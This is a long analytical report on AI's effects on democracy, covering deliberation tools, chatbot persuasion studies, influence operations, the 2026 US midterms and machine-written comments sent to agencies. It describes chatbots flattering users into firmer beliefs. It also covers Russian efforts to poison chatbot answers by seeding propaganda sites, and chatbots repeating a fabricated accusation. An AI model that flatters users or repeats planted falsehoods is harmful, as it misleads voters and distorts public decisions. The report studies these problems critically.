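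Information helps people judge, but a society must also reach decisions that the losers will accept. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that structured discussion among citizens helps with this, because people are more willing to accept an outcome they dislike when they think the process was fair and open to everyone. But these discussions are expensive to run. A citizens' assembly needs trained facilitators and a venue, and usually has 50 to 200 members.

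Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI for work that currently needs staff, such as prompting people to reflect before they post, grouping and summarising thousands of comments, and keeping discussion civil. Participants would still draw the conclusions. The proposal follows *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) in keeping language models out of formal decisions.

The leading experiment tested the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. Members of small British groups each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to members' criticisms. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the groups had no binding decision to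 make, so nobody had to accept a real loss such as a new tax or a hospital closure.

Some organisers already use software of this kind with the public. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* credits AI with very promising results in building consensus on divisive issues in Taiwan, but this claim comes from the introduction to a panel discussion, not from a measured effect. The anthropologist Janet Connor criticises Polis, a platform used to look for points of agreement among large numbers of comments. She argues that its developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find rather than something people achieve by talking, and that this produces "illusions of consensus".

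Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge a technical version of this problem: summaries by language models often underrepresent minority views. An official who reads only the summary could announce an agreement that a tenth of the participants did not accept. That apparent agreement would resemble the synthetic consensus that fake accounts produce, although every participant was real and nobody intended to deceive.

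The aim of helping people agree is also open to objection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises accounts of democracy in which "cool reasoning replaces the jostle of politics". Tenants and landlords may understand each other and still want different rents. A better summary of their views won't settle the conflict, and a process that treats it as a misunderstanding may favour whoever is content with the status quo.

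### Comparing chatbots with citizens' discussions

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how ordinary chatbots influence opinion. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens takes a survey about policy, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then takes the survey again. If chatbots move opinion in the same direction as this process does, their influence is probably closer to informing people than to manipulating them. People can accept this test without agreeing on which policies are right.

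The researchers had 4,088 Americans either discuss proposals from four earlier deliberative polls with one of six leading models or, as a control group, talk about travel. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot design. Nobody told the models to persuade. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views on at least one, and average views tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The control group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, which fits Matthews's expectation.

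Unlike the deliberative polls, which had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, the chatbots left it essentially unchanged. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, but not detectably more than in the control group. Convergence on facts therefore need not bring political opponents closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered their users, but did not test this. The deliberative polls may also have narrowed the gap because participants met people from the other side, which does not happen in a private conversation with a chatbot.

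### How flattery hardens beliefs

Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that AI will leave people without a shared understanding and so unable to make useful decisions together, the opposite of what Matthews predicts. This would most plausibly happen through sycophancy, since a model that agrees with everyone gives different people different answers.

A chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a new dam is unsafe, and asks a chatbot that they assume is right 80 per cent of the time. The user starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to one. If the chatbot agrees, the user should multiply these odds by four, because such a source is four times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. The new odds are six to one, or 86 per cent. If the user asks again in different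 words and counts the second "yes" as fresh evidence, the odds rise to 24 to one, or 96 per cent.

But if the chatbot agrees with whatever people already think, its answers carry no information, and the user should have stayed at 60 per cent. A neighbour who began at 40 per cent would hear the opposite from the same chatbot and finish at 4 per cent. The gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 92. They could correct for this if they knew how often the chatbot flattered people, but they have no practical way of finding out. If it flattered them half the time, for example, one agreement should raise the first user only to 69 per cent.

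United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* cites two papers from spring 2026, a mathematical proof from MIT and a preregistered Stanford study in *Science*, as evidence that excessive agreement from chatbots weakens people's grip on reality. Enríquez and colleagues also cite experiments by Rathje and others (2025), in which brief political conversations with agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, and thought the agreeable ones were less biased.

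Further trials by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, seem to contradict this, but they hardly test whether flattery hardens beliefs. The researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side, and neither instruction changed the results. But participants already agreed more with true statements than with false ones, so flattery would have strengthened many correct beliefs along with the mistaken ones. An AI that argues for random sides should also push some people towards the truth and others away from it. The measure of extremism counted only people who crossed from one side of an issue to the other, so it would have missed someone who went from mild to strong agreement. The trials are still fairly good evidence that flattery didn't make people less informed on average.

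Matthews says that sycophancy makes him doubt his own theory more than anything else does. He thinks that serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to reduce sycophancy. Asking an assistant single questions probably brings people's views closer together, while months of personal conversation may move them further apart. Which effect is larger across a population depends on how people use assistants. The chatbot experiments described here all used only short conversations.

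### Accuracy, ownership and trust

For the benefits to outweigh the harms, chatbots would first have to stay more accurate than the sources people would otherwise consult. A chatbot that is accurate on well-studied subjects such as climate change may not know this week's voting rules. Chatbots' accuracy also depends on institutions that AI may weaken. Vox notes that chatbots are taking revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, and that marketers are filling online forums with plugs in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

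The owners would also have to avoid interfering with the answers. Roper objects that AI has only replaced one set of gatekeepers with another that is less interested in challenging the powerful than most newspapers are. Grok has contradicted Musk, which is reassuring because it suggests that an owner can't easily give a model his own politics without making it worse at everything else. But in July 2025 a single misguided update, whatever its intention, reached every user at once and led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler".

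The commercial incentive to be accurate could also weaken. Brady and Finkel point out in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that free products funded by advertising make money by capturing attention. A company that sells AI to law firms needs it to give correct answers, but a company that relies on advertising may do better with flattering ones.

Even if the owners of AI systems were honest, their influence over public opinion would raise a problem of legitimacy. People who change their minds because a chatbot gave them reasons they could check have still judged for themselves, and *Just the Facts* suggests that this often happens. But if people stop checking, public opinion will follow the decisions of a few companies' staff, whom voters can't remove. That agreement would also be fragile, because a new owner or a frightened government could redirect it.

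Finally, people on all sides would have to keep trusting the answers, and accuracy alone may not ensure that they do. In the study of fact-checks on X, Grok rated posts from Republican accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic ones. Vox notes that this matches earlier research on who shares misinformation, but many Republicans will see it as bias. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey, 62 per cent of those who had used chatbots for political information thought them politically neutral, but some participants in the 2024 conspiracy study already believed that liberals program all chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in their experiment that a reputation for bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. People who distrust a chatbot today can also switch to one that agrees with them, while Americans who distrusted one television network's news in the 1960s had only two others to choose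 from, both much like it.

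## AI in real influence campaigns and elections

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose what the AI would do and compared its users with a control group. In real elections, governments and campaigns decide how to use AI, and researchers have to rely on evidence such as posts, websites and leaked documents. Researchers studying influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape public opinion or discussion, can learn a good deal from this evidence about what the operators did but much less about what they achieved.

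### Russia's Twitter operation in 2016

The best evidence on whether an influence operation changed votes comes from a campaign that predates modern language models. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the operation's height.

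*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers to Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. With the participants' consent, the researchers collected the posts of every account the participants followed and identified those from Russian accounts. They could then check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more than others did.

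Extrapolating from this sample, the researchers estimate that about 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds. But 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, participants' feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median participant had no Russian posts. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents.

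Exposure had no detectable relationship with changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. A broader measure of voting that included abstaining and choosing minor candidates gave the same result.

The study is less conclusive about the election result. Its best estimate is that exposure to the posts lowered Trump's vote share among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a gain of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points in the whole electorate. If those votes came from Clinton, the gap between the candidates would change by about 0.3 points. An effect that large could have tipped Michigan, which Trump won by only about 0.2 points. But Clinton would also have needed Pennsylvania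 and Wisconsin, where Trump's margins were more than twice as large as this effect.

The study also wasn't an experiment, and people with many Russian posts in their feeds differed from others in ways the researchers could only partly take into account. The results cover only Twitter, not Russia's alleged hacking and release of politicians' private material.

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the operation's failure partly to the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. Those limits were probably not the main reason it failed, because its posts still reached millions of feeds. Most of them went to people who already agreed, and other political posts far outnumbered them. AI could have written ten times as many posts without undecided voters seeing any more of them.

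### What AI added to a propaganda site

Later networks often attracted no attention. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers posts from six networks that it had traced to China and Iran and that had targeted the US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) received no likes, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026). DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped analyse the networks, and warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

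The Russian-run website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with made-up journalists. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Researchers could date the change because parts of the model's instructions sometimes appeared in the published text.

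*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles the site published before and after it switched to AI. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months without AI. It could also use a wider range of sources, because the model translated Russian articles and gave mainstream ones the political slant the operators wanted. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the leaked instructions show that AI did much of the work of producing the articles.

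The researchers then asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine from either before or after the site began using AI. Both sets persuaded readers to about the same degree, and readers found the site equally credible. The older articles were copied from other outlets, so the AI-written ones were about as persuasive as the work of established partisan media. AI therefore helped the operators publish more articles but didn't make each one more persuasive.

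Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper, which helped its operators pass off invented stories about Ukrainian corruption. One story falsely claimed that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly created similar sites, which suggests that AI also makes an operation easier to replace.

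### Why 2024 disappointed the pessimists

Nearly half the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt these elections. People running influence campaigns did try to use it. In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced the search of 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used in an "AI-enhanced" bot farm.

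Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the predicted disruption did not happen, although Romania annulled a presidential vote over an alleged covert online campaign. They give five reasons:

1. Persuading large numbers of people is hard, whatever the technology.
2. Voters already receive more information than they can absorb, so it is difficult to reach the intended audience.
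3. Campaigns made limited use of AI to tailor messages to individuals, and tailoring has limited effects.
4. Social and economic circumstances, culture and personal experience influence votes more than AI-generated content does.
5. People have established habits about where they get information and whom they trust.

The first three are consistent with the experiments on persuasion and advertising. The fifth matters most for deepfakes. Simon and Altay point out in *Generative AI and elections* that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve a video's quality but can do little to improve its source's reputation. They also argue that people who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it and could already find plenty online, so producing more doesn't mean that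 people will consume more.

Simon was already sceptical in 2023, so the argument is not just an explanation after the fact. Still, a single round of elections can't show what later technology will do, and much of the argument rests on older research into persuasion. AI could also have had an effect without causing visible disruption. Simon and Altay allow one exception, which is that AI content could have more influence in a data void, where there is little other information.

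### Changing what people talk about

An influence operation may achieve its aim without changing anyone's vote. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) considers how these operations affect the prominence of ideas, meaning how much people talk about them. A campaign can make an accusation prominent even if most people who discuss it don't believe it.

Linvill and Warren, who run the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, later measured this for a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) says the campaign has been publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence. It spreads false stories while hiding where they came from, a method that Clemson's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* calls narrative laundering. In October 2023, for example, the Nigerian news site The Nation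 carried an invented story that Zelenskyy's wife had spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery. Once a site has published a story like this, influencers introduce it to communities likely to believe it, and eventually ordinary people repeat it without knowing its source.

*Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), a Tech Policy Press interview with the researchers behind a PNAS study, describes how they followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance over a year and a half. For each story, they calculated what share of the X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained a distinctive word, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Before the yacht story appeared, hardly anyone used "Zelenskyy" and "yacht" together. In the week after its release, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy, averaged over the 11 stories.

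This is a clever measure, because people could hardly discuss the jewellery without mentioning Cartier and had no other reason to connect the name with Zelenskyy. But a keyword count includes posts that debunk or mock the story. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, so the average may leave out some that failed. And 11 weeks is a small part of a year and a half. If the volume of posts was steady and each story disappeared after a week, the stories took up about 1 per cent of the conversation over the whole period.

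The result doesn't contradict the null finding from 2016. Eady and colleagues compared people who had many Russian posts in their feeds with people who had few. If a story becomes prominent enough for politicians and journalists to discuss, it also reaches people who never had a Russian post in their feeds, so comparing the two groups would miss much of its effect.

A survey of voters would also miss any effect on officials. Linvill argues that a campaign can target policymakers who mistake online conversation for public opinion. A senator might hesitate to support military aid because constituents seem angry about a yacht, even if none of them has changed their mind about the war. The campaign would then distort a binding decision by giving the senator a false picture of public opinion.

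However, the PNAS figure can't show that this happened. It measures how much people on X talked about the stories, but the harm depends on what anyone did as a result. People could spend a week joking about the false story of Zelenskyy's Bugatti without affecting any decision. To show a political effect, researchers would need to link these bursts of attention to outcomes such as votes in Congress, questions to ministers or the topics newspapers dropped to make room for the stories.

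### The part human influencers played

The 8 per cent is the result of the whole campaign, and much of it was due to people. AI helped produce the fake news sites where some stories first appeared, but the campaign relied mostly on human influencers to spread the stories. WORLD's *Military strategy of misinformation* describes influencers as more effective than fake sites or paid articles because they belong to communities that trust them.

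Nobody has measured how the same stories would have done without AI. The evidence from DC Weekly suggests that AI saved its operators labour and made the site look busier, while the invented story and the influencers attracted the attention. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that people judge a claim by its source. The PNAS study is therefore good evidence that influence operations can change public discussion, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI is the reason.

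AI could matter more if people came to trust chatbots as they trust influencers. An operator who got a false story into a chatbot's answers would then reach people through a source they trusted, without recruiting anyone.

### Propaganda written for chatbots

Russian operators appear to be trying to influence what AI models tell their users. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so many researchers suspect that they are meant for AI models. A model may learn from the articles during training, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web.

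Audits of how well this works have produced very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, reported that when it asked ten leading chatbots about false claims it knew the Pravda network had spread, they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review that the chatbots they audited repeated Kremlin disinformation in 5 per cent of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8 per cent. They attributed this to data voids, where little reliable information is available, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

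GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a much higher rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 per cent of its 128. But GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a chatbot that searches the web may find only propaganda.

These percentages depend heavily on which questions the auditors asked, and none of them measures how often ordinary users receive false answers. If one political question in a thousand fell into a data void, and chatbots repeated propaganda in 70 per cent of those cases, only 0.07 per cent of all political answers would contain it. The share could be much higher for a few days if a false story broke just before an election and many people asked about it at once.

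*ШІ відтворює російські фейки*, a Ukrainian news report from ZN.ua, describes Demos research that found some AI models increasingly repeat Russian fakes. Leaked documents provide the best evidence of intent. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, examined 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files contain plans to influence search engines and chatbots through reference sites that imitate Wikipedia, media outlets and fake think tanks. They show what the agency hoped to do, and as a contractor it had good reason to make its plans sound impressive to clients.

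### Advertisements and fake accounts in the 2026 midterms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, concluded that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. It contrasted this with laboratory evidence that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing. By the US midterm elections in November, AI had become much more common in campaigns. No one appears to have published an estimate yet of how it affected turnout or results, so the evidence is mostly counts and tests from before the vote.

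The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified more than $137 million worth of AI-generated advertisements by October, 220 in all, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers its total almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Part of the increase could come from researchers getting better at detecting it.

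Some of these advertisements were plainly deceptive, such as one that depicted the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Others may have used AI harmlessly, and viewers could see that many of them were campaign advertisements. The count is therefore a better measure of how common AI has become than of how much manipulation took place.

It also doesn't measure persuasion. The average value was more than $600,000 per advertisement, which suggests that campaigns were still paying large sums to reach an audience. AI lowers the cost of producing a video but not the cost of showing it to voters. The field experiments on advertising are therefore still a reasonable guide to the effect of these videos, except where a fabricated scene is more believable or more damaging than a normal attack.

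Counts of fake accounts have a similar weakness. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, complaining about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies' profits. DiResta explains that a platform can trace accounts to a country through login patterns and IP addresses, but these don't always show who ran the accounts or whether the government directed them. Platforms used to share their data with outside researchers, who could check such claims and see whether anyone had noticed the accounts.

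So few accounts are unlikely to be responsible for much of the opposition to data centres, though companies or officials could cite them to dismiss real critics. In October, X suspended another 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Suspensions may rise because there are more fake accounts or because the platform has started looking harder for them.

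### A fake accusation repeated by chatbots

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar lie about the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024. It got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

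The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, its AI Overview search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the subject.

This is the exception Simon and Altay allowed for. The story was so new that reliable outlets had published little about it, and the chatbots repeated what they found. The case also weakens Simon and Altay's argument that AI can't make a source more trustworthy. A person who would ignore an anonymous account on X might believe the same accusation when it came from Google. Russian operators have long tried to spread their claims through sources people trust more. They placed articles in independent outlets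 in 2016, hired unwitting journalists in 2020 and paid American influencers in 2024.

Storm-1516 may not have meant to influence the chatbots, which may have picked up the story by chance. NewsGuard's test doesn't measure how many people asked chatbots about Talarico or saw the false answers. The 850,000 views could include repeat viewings and many people outside Texas. The case shows that a fabricated accusation can get from an anonymous account into widely used AI tools within a day, but the accusation's effect on the Senate race is unknown.

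### When chatbots get elections wrong by themselves

Chatbots can mislead voters even when no foreign government is involved. In September 2026, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms. But as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, Microsoft acknowledged that election information is difficult for AI because it changes quickly and can be incomplete, disputed or missing important context.

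Wrong answers from chatbots could matter even if chatbots persuade nobody, because a voter who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten answers about voting rules were wrong and that the errors were independent. Someone who asked three questions would then have about a 27 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The share who lose their vote should be much smaller, because many people would notice the mistake or check with their election office.

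Voters also see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Xinhua cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one voter in five planned to use AI to research a race, and about twice as many had already got election details from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source of election information. People may therefore treat these answers with caution, but the summaries reach far more of them than the campaign chatbots that got replies from less than 1 per cent of the people they contacted.

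In the United States, the left-wing group Run for Something has launched a platform that tracks what chatbots say about candidates and recommends ways to influence it, and the right-wing Center for Campaign Innovation has studied which sources chatbots cite. A campaign that publishes accurate information where chatbots will find it may help voters and fill some of the gaps in reliable information that propagandists exploit. But the same methods would work for getting chatbots to repeat a misleading attack, and voters might never learn that a campaign had influenced the answer.

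## Machine-written comments, letters and survey answers sent to governments

A letter to an agency goes straight to the people who make the decision, and the law often requires them to deal with it. Someone who sends 10,000 machine-written letters could therefore influence the decision without changing any citizen's mind. Posts from fake accounts affect a government only if officials notice them and mistake them for public opinion.

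### How effort used to limit the mail

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop of input, processing and feedback. People vote, comment on proposed rules, appeal decisions and request records. Officials weigh these inputs and publish their decisions, which guide what people ask for next.

The effort of writing to a government agency used to limit how many letters it received. A letter could take an evening, so most people wrote only about things they cared about, and staff could roughly keep up. With AI, writing takes almost no effort, but officials have no more time to read. Each letter may be polite, relevant and lawful, so a safety test that examines a model's answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

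Suppose a planning office can read 500 submissions a week and normally gets 400. Then 4,600 machine-written ones start arriving each week, bringing the total to 5,000. If the staff read them in order, the backlog grows by 4,500 a week, and after four weeks they are 36 weeks behind. If they pick 500 at random each week, they read only about 40 of the 400 genuine submissions.

Senders now have a reason to submit more letters, which makes the problem worse. If each letter has a 10 per cent chance of being read, a residents' group that sends 20 differently worded versions has about an 88 per cent chance that someone will read at least one. But if every group does the same, their odds all become poor again and officials have far more letters to handle. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game, in which each participant's sensible choice slows everyone down, as when drivers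 crowd onto the same road.

Records requests, like those that tied up Maricopa County's election office after 2020, take more work to handle than comments because someone has to search for the documents. The agency may also face a deadline. In California, agencies normally have ten days to decide whether they hold records they must release.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, repealed the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million public comments on the repeal. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

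More than 8.5 million of the fake 2017 comments on net neutrality came from a campaign against the rules, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Another 7.7 million apparently came from a single 19-year-old student who wanted to keep the rules, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* With simple software, one person had nearly matched the number of fake comments from the industry's campaign.

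Marketing firms hired to collect comments committed the fraud, and the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of it directly. A company can apparently pay for public comments without knowing how they are produced. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

We can't tell from the number of fakes whether they influenced the repeal. The two largest batches were on opposite sides, so they may have done more to make the comments useless as a guide to public opinion than to tilt them in one direction. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce comments that seemed genuine.

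### The vote in Southern California

The best-documented recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It proposed fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, along with sales targets for electric ones, and estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. In June 2025 its board rejected them seven to five, against the staff's recommendation.

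Before the vote, the agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, though most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility.

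The headline overstates the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI had written the comments.

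There is better evidence that some of the emails were not genuine. Several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who hadn't known about a letter sent in their name had more reason to reply.

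It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said it in a sponsored article about his own campaign. There were other pressures on the board:

- A federal prosecutor had warned its members, in the weeks before the vote, that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.
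- Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, after SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to object.
- About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about costs.

Lobbying had already weakened and delayed the rules before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*. But the rules would have passed with two more votes, so the emails could have changed the outcome by swaying only two members.

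A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area was much smaller. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company using AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for the work. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent anything. The regulator's staff later recommended a one-year delay, though Green doesn't show that the letters caused it.

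Eighty-five letters could give officials a false picture of local opinion, as synthetic consensus does on social media, even though they wouldn't overload any office. A few dozen may be enough to fool a small agency that rarely hears from the public. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several other American communities receiving floods of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. In North Carolina, two county commissioners discovered the problem when they replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents knew nothing about them.

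### Whether legislators can tell

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails on six political issues to about 7,000 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. Legislators replied to GPT-3's emails less often, by under two percentage points overall, and on three of the issues the reply rates did not detectably differ.

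The experiment is strong evidence that machine-written letters can pass as ordinary mail, particularly since today's models write much better than GPT-3. It is weaker evidence that the letters influence legislators, because a reply may be a standard paragraph from a legislator's assistant, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone voted differently. But even standard replies take up an office's time, and in this experiment much of that time went to answering constituents who did not exist.

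### Form letters and the counting of heads

Campaigns have sent form letters for decades, and officials have learned to discount them. An office can group 3,000 identical letters and note that one organisation was behind them. That works much less well when every letter is worded differently, because each one looks like the work of a person who cared enough to write it.

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that officials rely on the effort of commenting as a sign of what matters to people. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that AI would make this sign unreliable even if an agency could verify every sender's identity. A well-argued letter used to suggest that its author knew the subject or felt strongly about it, but now the sender may simply have asked a chatbot to write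 it.

The change has some benefits, because written comments used to unfairly favour people with education and free time. A tenant who struggles with written English can now send a letter as clear as one from the landlord's lawyer. In Britain, a couple who had spent hundreds of hours opposing a building conversion near their home built Objector, which scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts the letters. The service could overwhelm planning offices, but it also gives ordinary residents some of the help that developers already pay for.

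Another reply is that agencies weigh the arguments in comments rather than the number of people making them. American law invites the public to submit "data, views, or arguments" on proposed federal rules, and repeating an argument a million times doesn't make it better. This is a good reply where an agency has to justify its rule in court. It is less convincing for a body like the South Coast board, whose members include elected local politicians who, as representatives, should care how many people object.

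Officials also have to find the arguments before they can weigh them. If 50 of the 5,000 submissions in the example raise a new technical point, staff who read 500 at random will see about five of them. A model can also produce technical objections that look serious but turn out to be unsound when an expert checks the figures, and checking them takes far longer than writing them.

### What AI sorting can and can't do

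The most practical reply is that officials can use AI too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that agencies already have to prioritise comments. The US Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 on one air-quality standard. AI could group comments by the issues they raise, flag near-duplicates from a single source and record how the agency answered each objection.

This could solve much of the problem for comments on a general rule. If the 5,000 submissions contain only 60 different arguments, the staff can consider all 60 within a week. It would help less with benefit appeals or records requests, because each is a separate case that needs its own answer.

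Grouping also doesn't show how many real people hold a view. To find that out, the office has to separate genuine letters from machine-written ones, and any filter will miss some machine-written letters and reject some genuine ones. In a hypothetical example, a loose filter catches 95 per cent of the machine-written letters and rejects 5 per cent of the genuine ones, while a strict filter catches 98 per cent but rejects 15 per cent. If more than 500 letters get through, the staff again choose 500 at random.

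| Method | Genuine letters read, out of 400 | The same, if the flood is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | about 40 | about 4 |
| Loose filter | about 310 | about 70 |
| Strict filter | 340 | about 135 |

Either filter is much better than none. But the strict one rejects 60 real people every week, and the sender can undo most of its benefit by sending ten times as many letters, at almost no cost. Real detectors may do worse than these invented ones, because paraphrasing and light editing make AI text harder to detect, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note. A detector would also tend to reject people who used AI to improve their own letters, including some who most needed the help.

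Simpler filters can be just as unfair. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how commenters use evidence, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. That was reasonable for the study, but an agency that adopted the same rule would mostly exclude ordinary people, and a chatbot could easily write comments long enough to pass.

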